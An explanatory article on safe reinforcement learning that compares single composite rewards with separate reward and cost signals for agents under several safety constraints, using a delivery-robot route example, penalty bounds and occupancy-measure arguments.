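# Single composite rewards and separate reward signals for learning agents with several safety constraints

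## Rewards, costs and the two ways to combine them

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, called the agent, acts in an environment, receives a number after each action, and gradually learns behaviour that brings higher numbers. In a board game the number is easy to choose, such as one for a win and zero for a loss. Most tasks outside games have side conditions. For example, a factory arm must assemble a product without hitting the people next to it.

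Designers can handle safety constraints in two broad ways. One is to train the agent on a composite reward, a single number calculated by subtracting a penalty for each safety problem from the task score. The other is to train it on a vector signal, which keeps the task score and each safety measurement as separate numbers.

In "Reward is Enough", Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton proposed that maximising one cumulative reward could account for intelligence in general, and noted that a single number can represent a weighted combination of objectives. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied in "Scalar reward is not enough" that a single reward is a vector with one entry, so methods built for vectors also work for single rewards, but methods built for single rewards don't cover vectors. In practice, an agent with separate signals still has to combine them at some point, because it can take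 only one action at a time.

### The formal problem

At each time step $t$ the agent is in a state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$ and ends up in a new state. Its policy, written $\pi$, is the rule by which it chooses: $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$, so a policy may be random. The task reward $r_t$ scores progress on the task and leaves safety out. An action can pay off much later, so training aims at the expected return, the average total over time:

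$$J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, with $0 \le \gamma < 1$, gives later rewards less weight. $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over everything that can happen when the agent follows $\pi$.

Many algorithms train a second model, the critic, to estimate this total from any point. $V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ there first. Their difference, $A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$, is the advantage. The next update makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive, meaning it did better than the policy's average, and less likely if its advantage is negative.

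Safety enters through costs. Each constraint $k$ has its own cost $c_k$, which might be 1 when the robot hits something and 0 otherwise, and its own threshold $d_k$, the highest expected cost that the designer allows. Replacing $r$ with $c_k$ in the formula above gives the expected cost $J_{c_k}(\pi)$. With $K$ constraints the whole problem is then

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{c_k}(\pi)\le d_k,\qquad k=1,\dots,K$$

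This is a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Achiam, Held and colleagues called it standard and well studied in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), and *CSPO* (2026), a recent training method for safe agents, starts from the same formula. A policy is feasible if it meets all $K$ thresholds, and the problem is feasible if at least one such policy exists. There may be none, because a designer can easily set thresholds that no policy satisfies. Linear programming finds the best policy when the problem is small and the designer knows exactly how the environment responds, but the problem is harder for large neural networks acting in unknown environments.

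Some papers, such as *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025), state the costs as long-run averages per step, without discounting. A steady cost of 0.05 per step has an average of 0.05, but its discounted total with $\gamma=0.99$ is $0.05/(1-0.99)=5$. A threshold copied from one version into the other would therefore be wrong by a factor of 100.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) describes how reward and cost can each have a signal, a return, a critic and an advantage, with the sign reversed for cost. An action with a positive cost advantage is more dangerous than the policy's average, so the update should make it less likely.

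### A delivery robot with three routes

Suppose a delivery robot makes one trip a day by one of three routes. The routes differ in task reward, how often the robot collides with something, and how much it disturbs people along the way.

| | Task reward | Collision cost | Disturbance cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Middle | 7 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Long | 6 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Threshold | none | 0.05 | 0.15 |

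All the figures are averages per trip, so a collision cost of 0.10 means roughly one collision every ten days. Each day stands alone, which removes the need for discounting, and a policy consists of three probabilities $p_S$, $p_M$ and $p_L$ that add up to one. The CMDP becomes

$$\max\; 10p_S+7p_M+6p_L$$
$$\text{subject to}\quad 0.10p_S+0.05p_M\le 0.05,\qquad 0.10p_M+0.20p_L\le 0.15$$

The constraint error is the measured cost minus the threshold. For Short it is +0.05 on collisions and −0.15 on disturbance, so a robot that always takes Short breaks the collision limit. For Long it is −0.05 and +0.05, so always taking Long breaks the disturbance limit. For Middle it is 0 and −0.05, which meets both limits. Among policies that take the same route every day, only Middle is feasible. The formula also allows policies that mix routes at random.

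To build a composite reward, a designer picks a weight for each cost, $w_1$ for collisions and $w_2$ for disturbance, and gives the learning algorithm one number per trip, $r-w_1c_1-w_2c_2$. The average scores are then $10-0.10w_1$ for Short, $7-0.05w_1-0.10w_2$ for Middle, and $6-0.20w_2$ for Long. If both weights are 20, for example, the scores are 8, 4 and 2, and an agent trained on them learns to take Short. The formulas don't include the two thresholds, so the designer can account for them only through the choice of weights.

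With a vector signal, the learning algorithm receives three numbers after each trip, which for Short average 10, 0.10 and 0. Three critics can estimate these averages separately, and the training code can compare the collision estimate of 0.10 with its threshold of 0.05. The algorithm still needs a rule for choosing a route from the three estimates.

Separate reward estimates preserve information that helps explain an agent's choices. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical household robot that has destroyed a vase and whose owner asks what would have happened had it swerved. An agent with one value estimate can answer only that swerving was worth, say, 3.451 less. An agent with separate estimates might answer that swerving would have cut the risk to the vase to almost nothing but raised the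 risk of bumping into the family dog by 0.5%. The owner can then challenge the decision, perhaps because the estimate for the dog is wrong or because a slight bump matters less to the dog than the designers assumed. In the delivery example, the difference between the composite scores of 8 and 4 could come from a better task result, fewer collisions, less disturbance or any combination of these.

### Constraints and objectives

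The same measured cost can be treated as an objective or as a constraint. If it is an objective, a lower cost is always better, but if it is a constraint, reducing it further has no value in the CMDP once it is at or below its threshold.

In the CMDP, reducing collisions from 0.10 to 0.05 brings the robot into compliance, but reducing them further to 0 has no added benefit, so Long gains nothing from having no collisions. A composite reward with a collision weight of 20 adds one point for each of these reductions, because a plain weighted sum treats every cost as an objective. Above the threshold, a composite reward lets a large enough task reward make up for any number of collisions, whereas no task reward makes an infeasible policy acceptable in the CMDP.

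Bista describes constraint-based methods as separating "what we want" from "what must not happen". This slightly overstates the separation in the CMDP above, because its thresholds apply to averages. A collision threshold of 0.05 permits a collision every twenty days on average.

When all the numbers are objectives, there may be no single best policy. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy dominates it, so any change that improves one objective makes another worse. Compared as fixed choices, all three routes are Pareto-optimal. Short has the most reward and the least disturbance, Long has the fewest collisions, and Middle is better than Short on collisions and better than Long on reward and disturbance. A fourth route with reward 5, collision cost 0.05 and disturbance cost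 0.12 would not be Pareto-optimal, because Middle has the same collision cost and is better on reward and disturbance.

That fourth route would nevertheless be feasible, and Short, which is Pareto-optimal among the fixed routes, is not. The two properties answer different questions. Pareto-optimality rules out waste, and feasibility rules out policies that exceed a limit. (Allowing random mixtures enlarges the field, and a route that no other fixed route dominates may still lose to a mixture.)

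To choose among Pareto-optimal policies, someone has to supply a preference. Hayes and colleagues write it as a utility function, which maps the vector of expected returns to one number. A weighted sum is the simplest example. A utility function makes every pair of policies comparable, including the many pairs that would otherwise have no order.

### Five points at which the numbers can meet

During training, the environment produces rewards and costs. The algorithm turns these into advantages, then uses them to compute a gradient (the direction in which to change the policy's parameters). The updated policy then chooses actions. Designers can combine the separate signals at any of these steps or after training.

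The composite design, the most common one in robotics, combines rewards and costs in the reward itself. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) describes the usual practice in robotics as adding several reward terms into one number and running a standard algorithm such as Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy. The algorithm needs one critic and receives only the total.

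When signals are combined in the advantage, each signal keeps its own advantage, and the algorithm takes a weighted sum of these just before the update. *MO-Playground* (2026), a system for training simulated robots on several objectives, does this with a critic that outputs one value per objective. Methods that adjust the weights during training often combine signals this way too. In Bista's version, the policy learns from the reward advantage minus a multiplier times the cost advantage. Language models have a counterpart in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has no critic and scores several answers to the same prompt against each other. *DVAO* (2026), a method for training with several rewards, calls the two ways of combining signals "reward combination" and "advantage combination".

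In theory, the two methods give the same result, as the route example shows. If a robot picks each route a third of the time, its average reward is 7.67 and its average costs are 0.05 for collisions and 0.10 for disturbance. Short's advantages are therefore +2.33 on reward, +0.05 on collisions and −0.10 on disturbance. With both weights at 20, these combine to $2.33-1+2=3.33$. The composite scores of 8, 4 and 2 average 4.67, so Short's score of 8 is also 3.33 above average. The results no longer match if the code rescales each signal before adding them, which it often does. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) trained agents both ways with the same fixed weights and found that they behaved differently.

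Signals can also be combined **in the gradient**, with each signal keeping its own training objective and producing its own gradient. For the robot that picks each route equally often, the reward gradient points towards Short, the collision gradient away from Short and towards Long, and the disturbance gradient from Long back towards Short. A weighted sum of these gradients adds little to a weighted sum of advantages unless the algorithm first limits each objective's update separately. *One Policy, Many Styles* (2026), a study of humanoid robot control, compares that variant with combination in the reward and in the advantage, and also considers a rule that alters conflicting gradients. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the reason for waiting until this stage: summing the advantages earlier discards information about which objectives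 conflict. *ORPG* (2026), which trains language models, also computes one gradient per reward and then reconciles them, though the rule it tests handles only two rewards.

Achiam and colleagues' algorithm computes a single update without fixing weights beforehand. At each step, it looks for the policy change with the largest predicted gain in reward among changes that keep every predicted cost within its threshold and stay close to the current policy.

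An agent can learn a separate estimate for each signal and apply the combining rule only **when it chooses an action**. The robot could discard every route whose estimated costs exceed a threshold and take the remaining route with the highest estimated reward, which would be Middle. Hayes and colleagues describe the general form, in which the agent stores a vector of estimates for each action and uses a utility function to choose among the actions. If that function is a weighted sum, the problem is equivalent to training on a composite reward. A cruder option at the same stage is a shield, a separate module that blocks or replaces an unsafe action before it reaches the environment. Bista warns that the critic must then learn from the action the robot carried out, or it will credit the outcome to an action the robot never took.

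The last option is to train several policies with different trade-offs and let a person choose one after training. Hayes and colleagues use the example of a water reservoir, where farmers downstream want stored water and residents on the shore want no floods. Engineers would compute a set of good policies, and a local council would pick one. For the robot, the manager would choose from the table of routes.

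Methods that keep rewards and costs as a vector usually still combine them at some point during learning. Whether they do this in the advantage or in the gradient, they make one update to one set of parameters. Even a set of finished policies to choose from often comes from running an ordinary single-reward method many times with different weights. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines how existing algorithms reduce several objectives to one training signal and treats the weighted sum as their shared building block, including in methods that adjust the weights to enforce constraints.

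The designs also differ in who sets the weights. With a fixed composite reward, the engineer sets them before training, without having seen the resulting behaviour. With multipliers, the engineer sets thresholds, and training adjusts the weights based on the constraint errors. In *One Policy, Many Styles*, the task reward keeps a fixed weight while preference weights steer the robot's style of movement. Hayes and colleagues object to letting engineers choose the weights when the stakes are high. An engineer who writes the reward for a reservoir has to guess what the government wants and how changing the weights will affect the dam's operation.

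## Building a composite reward and choosing fixed weights

A fixed composite reward usually takes one of four forms, and many real rewards mix them.

### Four forms

The weighted sum gives the agent, at each step,

$$r_t-\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\,c_{k,t}$$

Including the thresholds in this sum does not change the ranking of the options. In the route example, subtracting $w_1(c_1-0.05)$ instead of $w_1c_1$ adds $0.05w_1$ to all three scores.

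A one-off penalty gives the agent the reward $r_t-Mv_t$, where $v_t$ is 1 if a violation happens at that step and 0 otherwise. This is a weighted sum with a 0-or-1 cost, but the designer chooses $M$ to be large enough that no gain on the task could make a violation worthwhile.

The third form ends the episode at the first violation. If that happens at step $T$, the agent collects only

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t r_t$$

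and the penalty is whatever it would have earned afterwards. Early in a promising episode that is a lot, and near the end it is almost nothing. If every further step carries a small negative reward, the agent even gains by crashing. Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*, built navigation tasks for a wheeled robot in two versions, one with obstacles that end the episode on contact and one with obstacles that the robot can drive through. They consider the drive-through version the main challenge for safe training, because the robot can collect more reward by cutting through an obstacle.

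The last form, which researchers have also tried for driving, is a product:

$$r_t\prod_{k=1}^{K}(1-v_{k,t})$$

Any violation at a step reduces that step's reward to zero. There are no weights to choose, and doubling the task reward doesn't change the agent's preferences. But the agent can lose no more than the reward for that step, and a second violation at the same step adds no further penalty. Suppose the costs in the route example are the chances of separate events on each trip. The average product is then $10\times0.9=9$ for Short, about 6 for Middle and 4.8 for Long, so the robot takes Short and collides once every ten days on average. The task reward must also never be negative, because a violation would raise a negative reward to zero.

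### Why one number is convenient

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue against fixed weights for strict requirements, but they also explain why people use them. A weighted sum is a single objective that ordinary training code can optimise. It works for any differentiable problem, and each training step takes about as much computation as it would without constraints. In reinforcement learning, it needs one critic and a standard algorithm such as PPO, with no multipliers to initialise, adjust and stabilise.

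A composite reward with fixed weights mostly saves engineering effort. Ramirez and colleagues found that training with a multiplier took 5.2% longer than training with a fixed weight on one task and 1.6% longer on another. But both were classification tasks, and the timings don't cover the extra critics that an agent with separate signals usually needs.

Marchesini and colleagues point out that a critic for a 0-or-1 collision cost learns only from collisions, so the agent has to visit many unsafe states before the critic's estimate is useful. A penalty removes the need for that critic, but the agent still has to hit something before it receives a plain collision penalty. To get round this, Marchesini and colleagues use a graded penalty. Their code samples states near a risky one and penalises the agent by the share of them in which its policy would pick the action to avoid.

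### Sweeping one weight

The route example shows how a fixed weight behaves. The table gives the average score of each route for different collision weights, with the disturbance weight set to zero.

| Collision weight | Short | Middle | Long | Route learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 7 | 6 | Short |
| 20 | 8 | 6 | 6 | Short |
| 39 | 6.1 | 5.05 | 6 | Short |
| 41 | 5.9 | 4.95 | 6 | Long |
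| 80 | 2 | 3 | 6 | Long |

At any weight from 0 to 39, the robot takes Short and collides at twice the permitted rate. At 41 it takes Long, never collides, and loses 4 of its 10 points of task reward. It also breaks the disturbance limit, which has no weight here. The robot never takes Middle, the only fixed route that meets both limits, because one of the other two always scores higher.

An engineer who watches only the collision rate would see it stay the same for a long time and then change suddenly. Near the point where the robot switches routes, the two best routes differ by only 0.1 points, so a small error in the value estimate could lead the robot to choose either one.

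The robot switches to Long at a weight of 40, which is the 4 points of reward it gives up divided by the 0.10 fall in collision cost. This threshold therefore depends on the scale of the task reward. If someone doubles the task reward, perhaps to speed up learning, the threshold rises to 80. With a weight of 41, which used to prevent every collision, the robot then incurs the full collision cost of 0.10 per trip, even though the safety term hasn't changed.

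### Too small and too large

*Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping* (Pham, De Magistris and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual dilemma, that a low collision penalty can make an agent reckless and a high one can discourage it from exploring. The paper's maze task illustrates this. The agent gets +10 for reaching the target and −10 for hitting the border or falling into the central hole, and either event ends the episode. Each step also subtracts 0.01, plus 0.01 times the distance to the target. An episode lasts at most 100 steps.

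An agent that stands still at distance 1 loses 0.02 per step, or 2 points in all. If it sets out for the target instead and arrives with probability $q$, it scores $10q-10(1-q)$ on average, ignoring the small step costs on the way. This beats standing still only if $q$ is above 0.4. Raising the failure penalty from 10 to 100 raises that threshold to 0.89. An untrained agent moves more or less at random and succeeds far less often, so it can learn to stand still before it has ever found the target. With a penalty of 1, even an attempt that is certain to fail scores −1, which is better than −2, so an agent that can't find the target does best to run into the nearest hazard.

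The right penalty for a trained agent may therefore be wrong for a beginner, and a fixed weight has to serve both.

### The cost of tuning by hand

Pham and colleagues point out that the only way to judge a candidate reward is to train a policy on it. Trying five values for one weight takes five training runs, and trying every combination of five values for four weights takes $5^4=625$. At an hour per run, that would take one machine 26 days. Reinforcement learning results also vary enough between random seeds that careful engineers would want several runs per setting.

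A better search method needs fewer runs, but it can't easily tune the weights one at a time. Ramirez and colleagues give several reasons: a weight has meaning only relative to the other terms in the reward, which may have different units; its effect is often nonlinear, as in the sweep above; a value that suits one task or network may fail on another; and weights for several constraints interact. A threshold, by contrast, is in the units of the quantity it limits, such as collisions per trip.

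### The argument against fixed weights

Ramirez and colleagues write about deep learning in general, where training minimises a loss. They argue only that a fixed weighted sum is often the wrong default for requirements that are not negotiable. If the problem is convex, meaning roughly that its curves bend only one way and have no separate valleys, the right weights make the constrained solution a minimum of the weighted sum too. But training problems for neural networks are rarely convex, and the right weights are rarely known in advance.

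Their example of the failure needs only one variable. Minimise $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, subject to $\sin x\le\epsilon$. Since $\cos x$ falls as $x$ grows, the best choice is the largest permitted value, $x=\arcsin\epsilon$. For $\epsilon=0.5$ that is about 0.52. The weighted version is to minimise

$$\cos x+c\sin x$$

The graph of this function lies above the straight line joining its endpoints, so the minimum is always at one end of the range. For any weight $c$ below 1, the minimum is at $x=\pi/2$, where $\sin x=1$ and the constraint fails. For any $c$ above 1, it is at $x=0$, where the constraint holds by a wide margin but $\cos x$ is at its worst value. At $c=1$ the two ends tie. No weight gives $x=0.52$, just as no collision weight makes the robot take Middle.

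Adjusting the weight during training reached the right solution at every limit Ramirez and colleagues tested, from 0.1 to 0.8, but only with damping, an extra term that stops the weight from overshooting. Without damping, training either oscillated around the solution or got stuck at an end.

To show how much work tuning can take, they trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits while using at most half of its connections. They began with penalty weights of 0.001 and 1, which left 84.5% and 25.3% of the connections active, and then repeatedly halved the interval on a logarithmic scale. The next five runs gave 68.1%, 54.2%, 39.0%, 46.9% and 50.5%. The last was within their tolerance of one percentage point, so meeting one target for one constraint took seven complete training runs. They cite earlier work in which a constrained method solved the same problem in a single run.

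This experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. The requirement was *at most* 50%, and the second run had already met it. Ramirez and colleagues say that going further below the limit than necessary hurt performance in that run, but its training accuracy was 99.97%, compared with 99.99% in the last run. The seven runs show what it takes to land close to a limit, which matters only when staying well below it meaningfully reduces performance.

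In a second experiment, a classifier had to give one class an average predicted probability of at least 70%. Ramirez and colleagues tried 20 fixed weights between 0 and 100. The average probability was between 50% and 54% with the 14 smallest weights and at least 75% with the other six, the best of which gave 74% accuracy. They then replaced the fixed weight with a multiplier, a weight that adjusts, and used the same 20 values as step sizes, which set how fast it adjusts. Fifteen of these step sizes brought the average probability to the 70% target, with 84% accuracy. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search might have found a suitable fixed weight between 1 and 2.15.

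Their last argument is about accountability. Raising a threshold from 0.05 to 0.10 openly relaxes a requirement, while lowering a weight from 41 to 39 can have the same effect but looks like routine tuning, and no stated limit shows the change. Their example is a classifier that has to treat two groups equally. An engineer could accept a small gap between the groups in exchange for accuracy and report only the accuracy.

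Ramirez and colleagues discuss five objections to their position:

- A penalty describes some problems better, for example when the designer merely wants less of something and has no natural limit in mind.
- It fits existing training code.
- It often works well enough after moderate tuning.
- Constrained training can oscillate or diverge, and the remedies bring settings of their own to tune.
- A model that meets its limits on the training data may break them on new data, although this applies to penalties just as much.

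They also exempt classical penalty methods, which penalize only the amount by which a cost exceeds its limit. If the penalty is $w$ times the excess of the robot's average collision cost over 0.05, Short scores $10-0.05w$, while Middle and Long incur no penalty and keep their scores of 7 and 6. Any weight above 60 then makes Middle the best of the fixed routes. However, the excess depends on an average over many trips, so the reward for a single trip can't show it.

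A team that trains on a composite reward can still be held accountable if it publishes a threshold, tests the finished policy against it and rejects any policy that fails. Lowering a weight then hides nothing, because the requirement is in the test. The team needs such a test anyway, since constrained training can miss its limits too. The team still has to search for weights, and in some cases no fixed weight works. But some requirements don't need a precise balance. If the aim is to avoid collisions whenever possible, the designer needs only a penalty that is large enough, and might be able to calculate it.

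### Calculating a sufficient penalty

*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023), short for "reward-only safe reinforcement learning", looks for the smallest penalty that makes the best policy safe whatever the task rewards are. The paper argues for correcting the reward instead of using constrained methods, because those methods require a cost function, which can be as hard to design as a reward.

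Their setting is narrow. Every episode has to finish in some final state, some final states are unsafe, and there is no discounting. A policy counts as safe if it makes the probability of an unsafe ending as low as possible from every starting state. That minimum may still be well above zero in a slippery environment. The reward that they assign to unsafe endings, called the Minmax penalty, is

$$\bar R_{\min}=\min\left\{R_{\min},\;(R_{\min}-R_{\max})\frac{D}{C}\right\}$$

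$R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest rewards for one step. $D$, the diameter, is the longest average time to finish among policies that are certain to finish. $C$, the controllability, measures how much the choice of policy affects safety. Each pair of policies has a largest difference, across states, in the chance of a safe ending, and $C$ is the smallest of these values over all pairs. The product $(R_{\max}-R_{\min})D$ is an upper limit on how much task reward an unsafe policy could gain, and dividing by $C$ accounts for cases where the safer policy is only slightly safer.

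Suppose a collision ends the robot's trip. Each trip is one step, so $D=1$. If task rewards can lie between 0 and 10, and the smallest difference in collision probability between routes is 0.05, the formula gives a penalty of $10/0.05=200$. In the sweep, any penalty over 40 was enough to make the robot take Long.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues state that any reward for unsafe endings below $\bar R_{\min}$ makes the best policy safe. This requires the range of rewards to include zero. It also requires $C$ to leave out pairs of policies that are equally safe everywhere, because a map with two safe routes would otherwise have $C=0$ and an infinite penalty. They also state that any reward above $\bar R_{\min}$ makes the best policy unsafe, which isn't true in general. Suppose an agent makes one choice, between a safe exit worth 1 and an unsafe exit worth 0. The formula gives −1, but the agent already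 prefers the safe exit when the unsafe one is worth −0.5, so a smaller penalty than the formula's can be enough.

Calculating $D$ and $C$ exactly requires knowing how every policy behaves, so the training algorithm instead uses the difference between the highest and lowest values the critic has predicted so far as the penalty. This amounts to assuming that $C=1$. The penalty grows as the range of predicted values widens during training.

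Nangue Tasse and colleagues first tested their learned penalty in a small grid with lava next to the start, where a random action replaced the agent's choice a quarter of the time. They averaged results over 70 runs of 10,000 episodes. Among fixed penalties from 0 to 5, small ones gave unsafe policies and large ones slowed learning, while the learned penalty balanced safety and learning speed well. It also grew when they made the grid more random.

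In the main test, a simulated robot had to reach a goal among hazards, and any collision ended the episode with a reward of −1. Nangue Tasse and colleagues compared TRPO, a standard algorithm, with three safety methods: TRPO with their learned penalty, TRPO with a multiplier, and the algorithm of Achiam and colleagues. Over ten runs, the agents with the learned penalty failed far less often than the others but collected less reward. The other two safety methods still collided often, even with a threshold of zero, the best setting the researchers found for them. The comparison somewhat favours the penalty method, which assumes that every violation ends the episode, because both the task and the measure of success fit that assumption.

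Nangue Tasse and colleagues acknowledge that limit. They also acknowledge that the method treats all unsafe endings as equally bad, although breaking a vase is not as bad as hitting a baby. The method can't aim for a threshold either, so the delivery robot would take Long every day even though its owner permits a collision every twenty days.

Ranking the penalties can deal with the vase problem. Leahy, Mann and Serlin (2023), in *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, build several levels of penalty from one multiplying factor. If the penalty for an ordinary step is 0.1 and the factor is 50, the penalty is 5 for passing through a bad region, 250 for passing through one of the worst regions, and 12,500 for the worst kind of ending. When the outcome of each action is certain, the factor is the number of extra steps the agent will accept to avoid a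 bad region. Finding its exact value again requires knowing how the environment responds. Leahy and colleagues suggest estimating it, using a rule of thumb, or choosing a very large number, though a very large number brings back the problem of timid learners.

### Lower bounds when the agent tracks its past cost

A cost limit for a whole episode creates another difficulty. An agent that has used up most of its allowance should act more carefully than one in the same place that has used none, but an ordinary state doesn't record the difference. Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, add the accumulated cost to the state. The agent pays no penalty while its total cost $X$ is within the limit $d$. Once $X$ passes $d$, it pays $w$ times the whole total, so training maximises

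$$J_r(\pi)-w\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[X\,\mathbf{1}(X>d)\right]$$

where $\mathbf{1}(X>d)$ is 1 if the episode exceeds the limit and 0 otherwise.

This allows a short proof of how large $w$ has to be. Let $J^*$ be the best possible return when costs don't matter, and $\bar J$ the best return of a policy that never exceeds the limit in any episode. That cautious policy pays no penalty, so the best policy for the penalised reward must score at least $\bar J$. Its task return can't be higher than $J^*$. The expected penalty is therefore at most $J^*-\bar J$. Every episode that exceeds the limit pays more than $wd$, so the chance of exceeding it is at most $\alpha$ whenever

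$$w\ge\frac{J^*-\bar J}{\alpha d}$$

Jiang and colleagues prove a similar bound for keeping the *average* cost within $d$, as a CMDP requires: $w\ge(J^*-\bar J)/(d-m)$, where $m$ is the most that episodes within the limit can contribute to the average cost under any policy. With several constraints, each has its own recorded total and weight, and the same bounds apply to each.

Using the bounds exactly requires knowing $J^*$ and $\bar J$, and finding $\bar J$ means solving a stricter constrained problem than the original. If no policy stays within the limit every time, $\bar J$ doesn't exist. The bound for the average can also be infinite, because $m$ equals $d$ if some policy always reaches the limit exactly.

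A designer can replace $J^*-\bar J$ with the whole range of possible returns, but the weight must then be much larger. In one of the test environments, a grid with pits, the agent gets 100 for reaching the goal and loses 1 per step for up to 200 steps, and the cost limit is 2. Returns span at most 300 points, so a weight of $300/(0.05\times2)=3000$ guarantees that no more than 5% of episodes exceed the limit. Jiang and colleagues found that weights of 1, 5 and 10 all worked well there, though they were limiting the average cost. A weight of 0.001 had about the same effect as no penalty.

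The bounds guarantee a feasible policy but not the best feasible one. In their experiments, Jiang and colleagues therefore start with a high weight and lower it by 5%, down to a floor, whenever a batch of recent episodes has stayed within the limit. One of their two algorithms also uses a separate cost critic to rule out actions, so its results don't come from the penalty alone. They admit that the starting weight and the floor may need tuning for each environment.

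## What a weighted sum can and cannot express

Nangue Tasse, Jiang and their colleagues calculated penalties large enough to keep an agent within its limits. Whether any weights lead to the *best* policy within those limits is a separate question. In the delivery example, the robot switched straight from Short to Long as the collision weight rose, and never took Middle. Describing a policy by how often the agent does each thing helps explain why.

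### Occupancy measures

The occupancy measure of a policy records how often the agent is in each state and takes each action there, with later visits counting for less:

$$\nu_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_t=s,\,a_t=a)$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes all the entries add up to one. Multiplying each entry by the reward for that state and action, and adding up the results, gives the expected return times the same factor:

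$$(1-\gamma)J_r(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}\nu_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)$$

The same formula holds for each cost, so the expected reward and costs are linear in the occupancy measure. If one occupancy measure lies halfway between two others, its expected reward and costs lie halfway between theirs.

Suppose an agent tosses a coin at the start and then follows policy A or policy B for the whole run. Its occupancy measure is the average of the two. The agent has to remember the toss, but a policy without memory can do equally well. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, goes through the proof: in each state, the new policy picks each action with probability $\nu(s,a)/\sum_{a'}\nu(s,a')$, which reproduces the whole occupancy measure. (Averaging the two policies' action probabilities state by state generally gives something else, because early actions change which states the agent reaches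 later.)

The achievable occupancy measures therefore form a convex set, which contains the straight line between any two of its points. With finitely many states and actions, the set has flat sides and finitely many corners. Each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same state. The achievable combinations of reward and costs form the same kind of shape.

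A weighted sum is a linear function on this shape, so it always reaches its highest value at a corner, though other points can tie. The thresholds of a CMDP cut off part of the shape, and the best remaining point often lies on the cut, between the original corners.

### Why no weight selects Middle

Each delivery trip has one state and one action, so the robot's occupancy measure is the three route probabilities. The achievable results fill a triangle with a route at each corner.

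An equal mix of Short and Long has reward 8, collision cost 0.05 and disturbance cost 0.10. Middle has the same costs but a reward of 7, so the mix scores one point more than Middle whatever the two cost weights are. Since the mix's score is the average of the scores for Short and Long, at least one of those routes must beat Middle by a point or more. Although Middle is a corner of the triangle, it can have the highest weighted sum only if task reward has a negative weight.

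So Middle is the best feasible choice among the fixed routes, but it isn't Pareto-optimal once random policies are allowed. The best feasible policy is an equal mix of Short and Long. A robot that always takes Short has to cut its collision cost by 0.05 to become feasible. Moving trips to Long loses 40 points of reward per unit of collision cost removed, while moving them to Middle loses 60. Moving half the trips to Long is just enough to meet the limit.

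With a weight of 40 on collisions and none on disturbance, Short, Long and every mix of the two score 6. The best feasible policy therefore ties for the top score with always taking Short and always taking Long, each of which breaks a limit. Only mixes that take Short on 25% to 50% of days meet both limits, and their task rewards range from 7 to 8.

Yet 40 is the right weight in the usual mathematical sense, because it is the Lagrange multiplier for the collision limit. Raising the limit from 0.05 to 0.06 would let the robot take Short on 60% of days and earn 0.4 more reward, or 40 per unit of collision cost. At that weight, all mixes have the same weighted sum, so training does not favor the ones that meet the limit.

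### An example in which the best policy must be random

Szepesvári gives an even smaller example with two states, left and right, where only the first step counts ($\gamma=0$). He states the constraint as a second reward that must average at least zero. Reversing its sign turns it into a cost that must average at most zero.

An agent that starts on the right can only stay there, which brings a reward of 1 and a cost of −1, in effect a credit. An agent that starts on the left can stay, for no reward and no cost, or move right, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. Let $\beta$ be the chance of starting on the left and $p$ the probability that the agent then stays. The averages are

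$$J_r=1-\beta p,\qquad J_c=\beta(1-p)-(1-\beta)$$

Reward falls as $p$ rises, so the agent should stay on the left as rarely as the limit allows. If $\beta$ is at most 0.5, it can always move. Above that, the best choice is

$$p^*=\frac{2\beta-1}{\beta}$$

With $\beta=0.6$ the agent should stay a third of the time, and with $\beta=0.75$ it should stay two thirds of the time. In the second case, the best policy earns an average reward of 0.5, whereas the only feasible deterministic policy, always staying, earns 0.25.

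An agent that starts on the left always faces the same two actions, but the best probability of choosing each depends on how often it would have started on the right, because credits from the right offset violations on the left. With a single reward and no constraints, the same deterministic policy can be best for every starting distribution, and such a policy always exists.

If we subtract the cost with a weight $w$, then on the left, moving scores $1-w$ and staying scores 0. The agent always moves if $w$ is below 1, always stays if it is above 1, and is indifferent at exactly 1. The correct multiplier is 1 for every $\beta$ between 0.5 and 1, but the correct $p$ runs from 0 to 1 over that range, so the agent can't work out from the multiplier alone how often to stay.

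Szepesvári compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays all three moves at random, every strategy has the same expected winnings, but an opponent who adapts can exploit any strategy other than playing at random. Similarly, the solution to a CMDP is one particular policy among those that have the same score. It is the one whose score would not change if someone re-optimised the weights against it.

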